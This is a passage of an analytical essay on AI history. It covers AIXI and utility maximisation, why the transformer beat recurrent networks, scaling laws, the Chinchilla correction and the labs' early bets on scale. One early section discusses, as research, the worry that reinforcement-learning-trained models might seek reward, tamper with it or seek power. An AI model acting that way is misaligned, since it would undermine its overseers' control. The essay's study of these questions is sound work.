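Hutter had identified the right objective, but his contest's rules favoured small programs, while frontier models became enormous. The size of an entry includes the program that unpacks the file, because otherwise a contestant could hide the text inside the program. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, 3,500 times the size of the original 100-megabyte sample, so a model of that kind could never have won.

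### Whether reinforcement learning brings the old picture back

Hutter described his approach as a path from induction to prediction, then to decision and action. Developers have since followed roughly that order, with text prediction first and reinforcement learning afterwards. An essay in AI Frontiers notes that the second stage resembles the training of AlphaZero, which found game strategies no person had taught it. The essay argues that if imitation made language models human-like, reasoning models "may swerve back in the other direction".

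Defenders of the older arguments say those arguments were always about where AI development was heading. They argue that companies want systems that can pursue difficult goals over long periods, because such systems are valuable, so the mildness of a chatbot is little evidence of what later systems will be like. They add that an agent with conflicting aims wastes effort by working for something and then against it. They therefore expect more capable agents to behave more as if they were maximising a single utility function, even if no such function appears in the code.

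Critics can answer that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. A rock, for example, maximises a function that gives the highest value to whatever the rock does. Drexler (2019) similarly notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even trivial agents can satisfy the formal conditions for rationality. The claim that an agent maximises utility only becomes interesting if the agent cares mainly about future outcomes and little about how it achieves them. Yet many people who achieve a great deal refuse to lie even when lying would help them and nobody would find out. Drexler also traces the rational agent back to an idealised model of human decision makers, and argues that advanced AI could instead consist of many services with limited tasks.

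No observation could refute the defenders' reply if they count every system that fails to maximise as not advanced enough. They would need to name a level of ability at which they expect maximising behaviour to appear. Critics who rely on the good behaviour of current models should likewise say what an agent would have to do to change their minds.

AIXI's behaviour depends on how much weight it gives each program at the start, which weakens the case that real systems will resemble it as they improve. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" choice of weights that makes the agent almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. The agent therefore never departs from the routine and never learns that its belief is false. Two AIXI agents with different starting weights can thus differ permanently, and it is unclear which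 of them real systems would resemble.

Some researchers still use the formula. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as the upper limit on a formal scale of intelligence. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) bases a safety proposal on a pessimistic version of AIXI. Once this agent expects high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar situations where it cannot rule out low ones, and it sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor. The proposal addresses the old worry that a capable reward maximiser will tamper with its reward or seek power.

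How far that worry applies to a language model trained by reinforcement learning depends on what the training produces. Drexler argued that such systems do not seek their rewards, because reward is a signal that adjusts the system and need not be its goal. But if developers reward a model for success on a very wide range of tasks, a tendency to do whatever earns reward is one of the few traits that would help on all of them. Reinforcement learning has made frontier systems more like AIXI in what their developers select for, but it has not given them AIXI's explicit search over plans. A model could get the same high score by aiming for reward, by aiming to finish the task, or by relying on a large collection of useful habits.

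## How foreseeable the transformer was

The transformer, which replaced convolutional and recurrent networks in frontier systems, first appeared in 2017. Its main component, attention, had been published by 2014, so anyone who followed machine translation research had about three years to work out what it might lead to.

### Where recurrent networks got stuck

As a formula, a recurrent network's state after word t is

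h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}).

A recurrent network's state has a fixed size, so reading the thousandth word takes no more computation or memory than reading the first. That suits text, which comes in order and can be any length. In early 2017, recurrent networks still had many of the best results in translation and language modelling.

The same equation makes recurrent networks slow to train, because a graphics processor can do thousands of multiplications at once but must still process the positions of a single text one after another. Engineers partly got around this by training on many sentences at once, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long texts can be processed together.

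The other difficulty is connecting words that are far apart. If each step preserved 95 per cent of the information about a word, only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, would remain after 50 steps. The slopes that gradient descent uses shrink in a similar way as training passes them back through the steps, so the network has difficulty learning that a distant word mattered. The LSTM loses much less per step, but the path between two words still grows with every word in between.

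### Attention in a three-word sentence

With attention, the path is a single step. Once the formula for attention includes its scaling constant, √d_k, the weight that word t gives to word s is

a_ts = exp(q_t · k_s / √d_k) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d_k),

where d_k is the length of the lists q and k. Suppose a network is reading "Old keys rust" and has to settle whether "rust" is a noun or a verb. With lists of four numbers, √d_k is 2, and the calculation might go like this:

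| Word | q · k | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| keys | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| rust | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The output is the average of the three words' content lists, using these weights. If one number in each list is 1 for a plural noun and 0 for any other word, that number is 0.67 in the output. Later layers can use this as evidence that a plural noun came before "rust", which is therefore probably a verb.

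Training can go badly without the division by √d_k. If the entries of q and k are independent with a variance of 1, the dot product of q and k has a variance of d_k. The 2017 transformer used lists of 64 numbers, so a typical product would be around 8, and e⁸ is almost 3,000. One word would often get nearly all the weight, and the slopes would be close to zero. The transformer also runs eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer, with different learned weights, so that the network can represent several kinds of relation at once.

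Training processes all positions of a text at once, so the network has to keep each position from using the words it must predict. It sets the attention scores of all later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The trained model still writes one word at a time.

### The cost of each layer

Vaswani and colleagues compared the two operations roughly as follows for a text of n words, with d numbers for each word. The last two rows put numbers into their formulas.

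| | Attention | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per layer | n²d | nd² |
| Steps that must happen in order | A constant number | n |
| Longest path between two words | Constant | n |
| Computation for n = 50, d = 512 | 1.3 million | 13.1 million |
| Computation for n = 1,000,000, d = 512 | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |

A self-attention layer takes n/d times as much computation as a recurrent layer, where n is the number of words and d is the length of the vector that represents each word. When d is 512, attention takes about a tenth as much computation for a sentence of 50 words, the same amount for 512 words, and almost 2,000 times as much for a million words. It takes fewer sequential steps at every length.

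These formulas leave out constant factors and the feed-forward part of each transformer layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller count. By its formula, matching words against each other takes as much computation as the rest of the network only when the number of words in the text is about 12 times d, or some 6,100 words for d = 512. For wider networks, the text must be even longer.

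Few sentences approach 512 words, so translation suited attention very well. Vaswani and colleagues saw the problem with long texts and proposed letting each position attend only to its r nearest neighbours, which would take on the order of rnd operations.

### 2014: attention as an aid to recurrence

Neural translation systems in 2014 usually used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a single list of numbers, and another, the decoder, to write the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single list was a bottleneck. Their system kept the encoder's state at every source word, and the decoder took a new weighted average of those states before writing each word of the translation. A small network calculated the weights, and gradient descent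 trained all the parts together.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" measured the effect of attention in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and short phrases match a human translator's. After training on English sentences of up to 50 words and their French translations, the system scored 17.8 without attention and 26.8 with it. The gain was clearest on long sentences. In one of them, the system without attention translated a doctor's "status as a health care worker" as his state of health.

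A conventional system based on phrase counts still scored higher on the whole test, with 33.3 against 28.5 for the attention model after longer training. The attention model scored higher only on sentences without unknown words, by 36.2 to 35.6.

An informed reader could have concluded that neural translation would probably overtake phrase-based translation and that it would use attention. The results gave no reason to abandon recurrence. The decoder averaged states from a recurrent network, which had already added information from the surrounding sentence to each state. On this evidence, the natural forecast for 2020 was a bigger recurrent network with better attention.

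### 2016: a model that relied mainly on attention

*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh et al., 2016) addressed the narrower task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model used attention to line up words in one sentence with words in the other, then compared the matched parts. It set a new best result on a standard dataset with almost ten times fewer parameters than the LSTM systems, and its basic version ignored word order.

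Recurrence was therefore unnecessary for at least one language task, which was modest evidence about the others. A program can often spot a contradiction from a pair of words such as "asleep" and "running", whatever the order of the other words, but it needs word order to translate a sentence. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four authors, still concluded that other language tasks could do without recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues credit him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with attention and with starting the effort to test the idea.

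Other researchers were trying to escape the sequential bottleneck with convolution. DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S both processed all positions in a sentence in parallel. They needed more layers to link words that were further apart, but ConvS2S, released a month before the transformer, already outscored Google's main recurrent system.

Even the transformer's inventors had been working in several directions. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote a 2016 paper on whether a convolutional design could replace attention. Noam Shazeer's translation system of January 2017, which had the best single-model scores before the transformer, was a recurrent network with a mixture of experts. A forecaster who read all of this in May 2017 had good reason to expect that the next design would train in parallel, but convolution was probably the better guess for its architecture.

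### June 2017: the scores and the authors' plans

The table compares the transformer with the strongest earlier systems in the 2017 paper. An ensemble combines several separately trained models, which improves the score but multiplies the computation required.

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Training operations, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
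| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Recurrent with mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The transformer clearly beat every earlier system at translating English into German. The small model did so after 12 hours of training on eight graphics processors, and the large one trained for three and a half days. The results for French were closer, and the small model scored below every other system in the table. "Attention Is All You Need" gives the large model's French score as 41.8 in two places and 41.0 in a third. The lower figure would put the large model behind the ConvS2S ensemble.

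Vaswani and colleagues claimed a new state of the art in translation using a fraction of the usual training computation. Their model also came close to the best specialised system at parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. They foresaw that the design would be general, and planned to extend it to images, audio and video, to try restricted attention on long inputs, and to make generating text less sequential. The design became dominant through pretraining on unlabelled text and much larger models. Their stated plans mentioned neither, although their own tests had shown that bigger versions did better.

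Informed outsiders at first saw the transformer as a good translation model. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, a survey first released in August 2017, describes it under the heading "Parallelized Attention" and reports "positive results" and shorter training. Sasha Rush, who was then running an open-source translation project, said in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast that the transformer was obviously useful to him right away, but that he doesn't think he could have foreseen its importance for the rest of machine learning. Hindsight bias tends to make people overestimate what they could have foreseen, so his admission is fairly good evidence that the transformer's wider importance was hard to foresee.

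In language modelling, one result even seemed to favour the older family of recurrent networks. In July 2017, Gábor Melis and colleagues at DeepMind reported that a well-tuned standard LSTM did better than several newer designs, though they had not tested the transformer.

### 2018: GPT-1 and BERT

In June 2018, OpenAI pretrained a 12-layer transformer, now known as GPT-1, to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. It then fine-tuned the model on 12 language tasks and beat the best earlier results on nine. When OpenAI replaced the transformer with an LSTM and kept the method the same, the average score fell by 5.6 points. In October, Google introduced BERT, a model trained to predict randomly hidden words from the words on both sides, which set new records on 11 tasks.

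By the end of 2018, a careful reader could have expected transformers to dominate work on language. The case was much weaker at the start of that year. Pretraining was already spreading, but two prominent examples, ULMFiT in January and ELMo in February, used LSTMs. People who already specialized in language were best placed to notice the change.

### Why some researchers stayed with the alternatives

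Some researchers suspected that the transformer owed its success to training tricks that would help any network. In 2018 Mia Xu Chen and colleagues at Google applied several of those tricks to a recurrent network, which then beat the transformer on both of the original translation tasks. In 2019 Felix Wu and colleagues, working with Facebook, did something similar with a convolutional network. It scored 29.7 on English to German, and the computation it needed grew only in proportion to the length of the text.

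The difficulty of handling long texts kept researchers looking for alternatives to the transformer. The state-space model S4, which Albert Gu and colleagues published in 2021, is conceptually closer to a recurrent network than to a transformer. Rush was impressed by its results on various tasks, and he was also drawn to it because he wanted to believe a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new.

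These researchers were not being stubborn. For translation in 2018 and 2019, the published scores supported them.

### How large the transformer's advantage was

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, 1,024 tokens at a time, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. This is consistent with how LSTMs work, since their fixed-size state must hold more as the passage goes on. It also helps explain why the results were close in translation, where the passages are single sentences.

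The same study found that the shape of a transformer hardly affected its loss. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The LSTM comparison therefore does not mean that every choice of architecture is important.

Later work measures the transformer's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method needs more computation to reach the same loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 103 published transformers with 127 other models and put the gain at about 7. On a logarithmic scale, that is a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, thought the gain could exceed 50 with enough computing power, and cited earlier research in which LSTMs were more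 efficient at small scales.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested directly whether the gain depends on scale. They trained both kinds of network at many sizes on the same web text and subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of what no model could remove. What remained fell as 86.2 C^(−0.093) for the transformer and as 39.7 C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is the number of training operations. Setting the two expressions equal shows how much computation the LSTM needs, C_L, to match a transformer trained with C_T:

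C_L / C_T ∝ C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_T^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 within the range of the experiments. Extending the trend lines gives an advantage of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute. At 2023 levels it would be 352, even for an early kind of transformer whose developers divided their compute poorly between model size and data.

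The figure of 352 is uncertain. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and typical training runs in 2023 used tens of thousands of times more computation than the largest of these experiments. Making the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger could change the estimate of total algorithmic progress since 2012 from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the LSTMs. On the other hand, their training passages were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan's results suggest that longer ones would have put the LSTMs at a greater disadvantage.

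The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The result could also explain part of the disagreement between the estimates, because averaging over small and large models hides a gain that grows with model size. Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho's study with a figure of 60, which is hard to reconcile with 7.

The same experiments compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, including rotary positions and RMSNorm. The exponents were almost the same, 0.093 and 0.089. On this evidence, the switch to the transformer improved training efficiency far more than later changes to its components. In the reconstruction for 2023, the switch accounts for 72 per cent of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

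Researchers with small computers can easily overlook a method whose advantage grows with scale, as happened with neural networks. Someone who invented the transformer in 2012 and tested it on a single graphics card might have found it no better than an LSTM, published the negative result and moved on. A careful forecaster would then have counted that result as evidence against attention.

### If nobody had invented the transformer

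Those who think another family of designs would have worked nearly as well can point to the recurrent and convolutional networks that matched transformers at translation. They can also note that pretraining began with LSTMs, so the training recipe did not depend on the transformer. Hybrids such as Kimi K3 now process most of their input with a running state. Comparisons made today also unfairly favor transformers, because thousands of engineers have spent years improving them and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Rush describes how this advantage reinforces itself, as chipmakers build hardware for the design that works, which makes it work better and makes alternatives harder to explore.

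The case against this view rests mostly on scale. Translation models were small and their texts short, and the architecture families differ least under those conditions. A gap that widens with computation would have mattered much more for a model the size of GPT-3. Today's competitive recurrent designs are also weak evidence for the view, since their designers worked out how to train them in parallel and borrowed much from attention. Even K3 still uses some ordinary attention.

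A rough calculation gives an idea of the delay. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers would have needed

ln 352 / ln 4.1 ≈ 4.2 years

of extra growth to make up for the lack of the transformer in 2023. With the gain of 7 from Ho's study, the answer is 1.4 years. Both figures are probably too low for LSTMs, because they count operations and ignore how long a network takes when it has to perform them in order. Investors might also have been slower to pay for larger models if the results had been worse.

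The calculation also assumes that nobody would have found the transformer later, which is hard to believe. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that a method whose advantage grows with scale becomes easier to discover as computers improve. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that nobody could have missed it. The argument is persuasive as long as somebody tries the idea, and by 2016 the people who would try it already had most of the parts. Convolutional networks might have led for a few years before somebody found the transformer.

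In 2016, a forecaster could have predicted one property that the successful design would need, which was the ability to train on all positions in a text in parallel. Processors were gaining speed by doing more operations at once, and recurrent networks could not take full advantage of that. The prediction was specific and could have failed, and the evidence for it was in print. But it would also have come true if descendants of ByteNet had become dominant instead of the transformer, so a safety researcher could have learned little from it about what she would find inside the network.

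## What the laboratories' bets on scale show about foresight

In the three years between the transformer paper and GPT-3, a few people, most of them at one company, became convinced that much larger networks would be worth their cost. Judging whether they foresaw the result or made a lucky gamble requires looking at what they wrote and spent beforehand.

### Baidu's learning curves

The best early evidence came from the Chinese company Baidu. There Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how a network's error falls as its training data grows. They cut each dataset into slices that roughly doubled in size, and looked for the best size of network for each slice. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields they tested, the error followed a power law,

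ε = α m^β,

where m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. The last column below uses their exponents to work out what ten times more data would do.

| Task | β | Fall in error from ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
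| Image recognition | −0.309 | 51% |

The comparison is rough because the tasks use different measures of error. Still, a reader in 2017 could easily have concluded that language was the worst area in which to spend money on scale.

Similar curves had already been published. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu cite one from 2001, and *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several more from 2015 to 2018. Hestness and colleagues also found that a better architecture lowered the whole curve but did not change its slope, and suggested that researchers could therefore compare architectures on small datasets, using little compute. They had not tested the transformer, whose curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so a comparison on small datasets could have missed its advantage on larger ones.

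Baidu had published evidence that scaling was predictable, but OpenAI built GPT-3.

### OpenAI's emails about computing power

OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, one of them, wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless". According to OpenAI, the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017, OpenAI's leaders tried to calculate how much computing power AGI would take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year.

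In July 2017, OpenAI had just found that its work on the video game Dota needed far more computing power than it had expected. On 12 July, Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email, which OpenAI later published, that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, but that AGI could probably be built with "less than $10B in hardware". In another email, quoted by Fortune (2024), Elon Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it".

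OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish in 2024 to answer a lawsuit by Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many more that the case made public. The case reached a jury in 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reports that Musk's three days of testimony cast doubt on parts of his story. But the 2017 emails are older than GPT-1, so hindsight cannot have changed their wording. They are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders expected to need enormous computers, but much weaker evidence that they foresaw the design of later systems, since the project that convinced them was an agent that played a game.

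Dario Amodei, who worked on speech recognition at Baidu before joining OpenAI, has said that he wrote an internal memo in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute". By his account, it argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic things, such as the amount of computing power, the quantity and quality of data, and a training objective that keeps working as the system grows. It did not single out language models. The memo deserves less weight than the emails because Amodei described it in interviews years later, after events had proved him largely right.

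### "The Bitter Lesson" and GPT-2

In March 2019, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He looked back over 70 years of AI research and argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that use more computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge. He named two such general methods, search and learning.

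Many other designs would have fitted Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as well as large language models do, although it is often treated as a prediction of those models. Game-playing agents that learned only from their own experience are one example, and they were closer to Sutton's own research. In 2025 he called language models a dead end because they learn from what people have written rather than from the results of their own actions.

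GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced a month before the essay, was a more specific clue. OpenAI trained the model in four sizes, and each predicted text better than the next smaller one. According to OpenAI's paper, even the largest had not learned all it could from its training text. Anyone who read this could expect a larger model to predict text better, though nobody could yet calculate by how much.

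### What ten times more computing power buys

Kaplan and colleagues supplied the calculation in January 2020. For models of the best size for their budget, they found that

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where L is the average loss per token, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. A tenfold rise in C multiplies the loss by

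10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89,

so the loss falls by 11 per cent. Halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times more computing power. The table puts numbers into the formula. Its last column is e^(−L), the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token.

| Training, in petaflop/s-days | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
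| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.76 | 17.2% |

GPT-3 came out four months later. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts its loss at about 1.73, based on a curve in the GPT-3 paper. The test texts differed, so the match is less exact than it looks, but a formula fitted to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters had worked well for one with 175 billion.

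Gwern also writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have mixed units. His figure for GPT-2, 3.3, is in bits, while his figure for GPT-3 is in nats, which are based on the natural logarithm. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter.

No theory guaranteed that the line would stay straight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a "local empirical model" whose slope can vary with conditions. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own scaling law to break down eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly.

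### The Chinchilla correction

Training a transformer takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised favoring size. With ten times the computing power, they recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger and using only about 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models as large as GPT-3.

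Two years later, a DeepMind team reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and estimated the best balance in three ways. One compared points along many training runs, another varied the size of the model at each of nine fixed budgets, and the last fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b.

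E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little training. All three methods implied that the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training text (D) should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computing power should be used to train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text.

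The team then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same budget as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, but a quarter of the size.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

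Chinchilla beat all the others on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's budget of about 3.15 × 10²³ operations would have suited a model of

√(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰

parameters, or 51 billion, trained on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI had made GPT-3 more than three times too large.

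Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on two features of the 2020 experiments. Most of the models were small, and all used the same schedule for reducing the size of the training steps, which made shorter runs look worse than they could have been. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the disagreement in 2024 and found that the schedule mattered little. They traced the error to other details, including how the 2020 paper counted the computation in the last layer.

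The 2020 paper's own laws contradicted each other at large enough scale, a sign that something was wrong. Under its advice, the amount of text would grow only as C^0.26. Its law for data set a minimum loss for that much text, and this minimum would fall as about C^(−0.025), half as fast as the predicted loss. The predicted loss would therefore drop below the minimum at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this and suggested that transformers might by this point have learned everything they reliably could from text. Chinchilla's balance mostly removes the contradiction, because if text grows as C^0.5, the minimum falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the loss itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, far beyond the supposed limit.

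The best balance between parameters and training tokens also depends on the quality of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for better data. A company with many users may also choose to train a smaller model for longer than the formula's optimum, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

This mistake was about the design's proportions, since Chinchilla was still a transformer that learned by predicting text. But it lasted two years and affected the most expensive models in the world, even though the people who made the mistake had better data than anyone else.

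### Average error and particular abilities

The laws predict the average loss over a large amount of text, and an important ability may hardly affect that average. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has not learned which pronoun goes with the name has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character. Mistakes in reasoning are rarer and affect the average even less.

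In GPT-3, a small predicted difference in loss came with a large difference in arithmetic ability. According to OpenAI's paper on the model, the version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right only about half the time, while the full model got practically all of them right. Kaplan's law for model size predicts that the full model's loss would be only about 18 per cent lower.

Some of this suddenness comes from the way tests are marked, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose an answer counts only if all five of its steps are correct. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time passes 8 per cent of the questions, and one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time passes 59 per cent, so a gradual improvement looks like a jump. This helps to explain a jump after it has happened, but a forecaster in 2019 would have had to know how reliable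 much larger models would be at each step of each task to predict one.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared the fall to economic growth, which does not show what technologies are behind it. Gwern asked in his essay whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

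### What a bet reveals about belief

People often cite OpenAI's spending as proof of its foresight. But a bet is worth making whenever

p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success and c is the cost. The break-even chance is therefore c / V. If a training run costs $10 million and success would be worth $1 billion, the run is rational at anything above

10 million / 1,000 million = 1 per cent.

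Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train. At the same payoff, that cost would lower the threshold to 0.5 per cent, so someone who thought the model would almost certainly disappoint could still have approved the spending.

The threshold rises when the stake is a large part of what the gambler owns, because several losses in a row could then end the game. A standard rule for long-run growth, the Kelly criterion, recommends staking a fraction of one's wealth equal to

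f = p − (1 − p) / b,

where b is the profit per dollar if the bet succeeds. Take an organisation with $135 million, roughly what OpenAI raised as a non-profit, and the same $10 million run. The stake is 7.4 per cent of its money and b is 99, so the rule requires p to be about 8 per cent. That is much more than 1 per cent but still far from confidence.

The bet was easier for OpenAI because it could go in stages. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were cheap and provided evidence before the company paid for GPT-3. OpenAI also had little to lose. Gwern argues that it could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own approach, because DeepMind had far more staff and Google's money. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, described the mood during the Dota project as "We just kept waiting for the magic to run out," which suggests that OpenAI was testing an idea it thought might be false.

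OpenAI's restructuring in 2019 is stronger evidence that it believed in scale. It set up a for-profit company under the non-profit to raise money for computing power, which lost it considerable goodwill and later led to lawsuits. But the same computers could have trained game-playing systems or robots just as well as language models, so the restructuring doesn't show that OpenAI foresaw which kind of system would succeed.

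A laboratory's decision not to bet on scale is equally hard to interpret. By OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had used about half as much computing power as GPT-3 later did. DeepMind had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-3 in 2017, so its leaders either thought the idea was unlikely to work or thought they had better uses for the machines.

### The other bets

In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. This work was an ancestor of GPT-1, but at the time it was a small project compared with OpenAI's work on games and robots.

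The table lists some of the main bets of the period. The descriptions of DeepMind and Google Brain follow Gwern, who judged both laboratories from outside.

| Laboratory | Bet | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents that learn to play Dota | Beat the world champions in 2019; OpenAI then ended the project |
| OpenAI | Dactyl, a robot hand trained in simulation | Handled a Rubik's cube in 2019; OpenAI had disbanded the team by 2021 |
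| DeepMind | Reinforcement learning, with parts modelled on the brain and added one at a time | Merged with Google Brain in 2023 to build the Gemini language models |
| Google Brain | Mixtures of experts, for products such as Google Translate | Now a common component of frontier models |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | Learning from unlabelled images and video, among much else | Meta released the Llama language models from 2023 |
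| Vicarious | Vision networks with structure borrowed from the brain | Alphabet bought the company in 2022 |
| Geometric Intelligence | Learning from very few examples | Uber bought the company in 2016 |

Gwern attributes to DeepMind what he calls the *weak scaling hypothesis*, that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of the mind and can then make each part larger. He attributes to Sutskever, Amodei and others at OpenAI the *strong scaling hypothesis*, that one simple architecture will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour if people keep enlarging it and its training. Few laboratories followed OpenAI at once, even after GPT-3. Five months later, no other laboratory had published a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model.

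Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's laboratory, foresaw the outline of ChatGPT's training recipe without betting on language models. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the bulk, learning from labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. ChatGPT's training six years later had those stages in about those proportions. But LeCun did not expect the bulk of the learning to come from predicting text, and he still rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence.

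Several of the losing bets also look better now than they did in 2020. Most of the leading open models use the mixture-of-experts design that Google Brain bet on, and the reinforcement learning that DeepMind favoured is now a large part of training. A ranking of these laboratories by foresight would have been different in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, than in 2020 or 2026.

### A good theory or a lucky survivor

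Believers in scale can make a strong case. Sutskever wrote about exponential spending in 2017, Kaplan's curve came out before GPT-3 and roughly fitted it, and the gains continued when other companies copied the method. Gwern counts Dactyl and the Dota agents as tests of the same hypothesis as GPT-2, because they too used simple algorithms and a great deal of computing power. On this reading, OpenAI was testing one theory across several projects rather than choosing projects at random.

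A sceptic would say that dozens of groups made bets and we study the emails of the group that won. The founders of Vicarious probably wrote confident emails too, but no lawsuit has publicised them. Gwern's list of people who saw deep learning coming has the same weakness, since he made it after deep learning had succeeded. Sutskever's two great successes, AlexNet and GPT-3, are also not fully independent tests, since both followed from the belief that larger networks work better.

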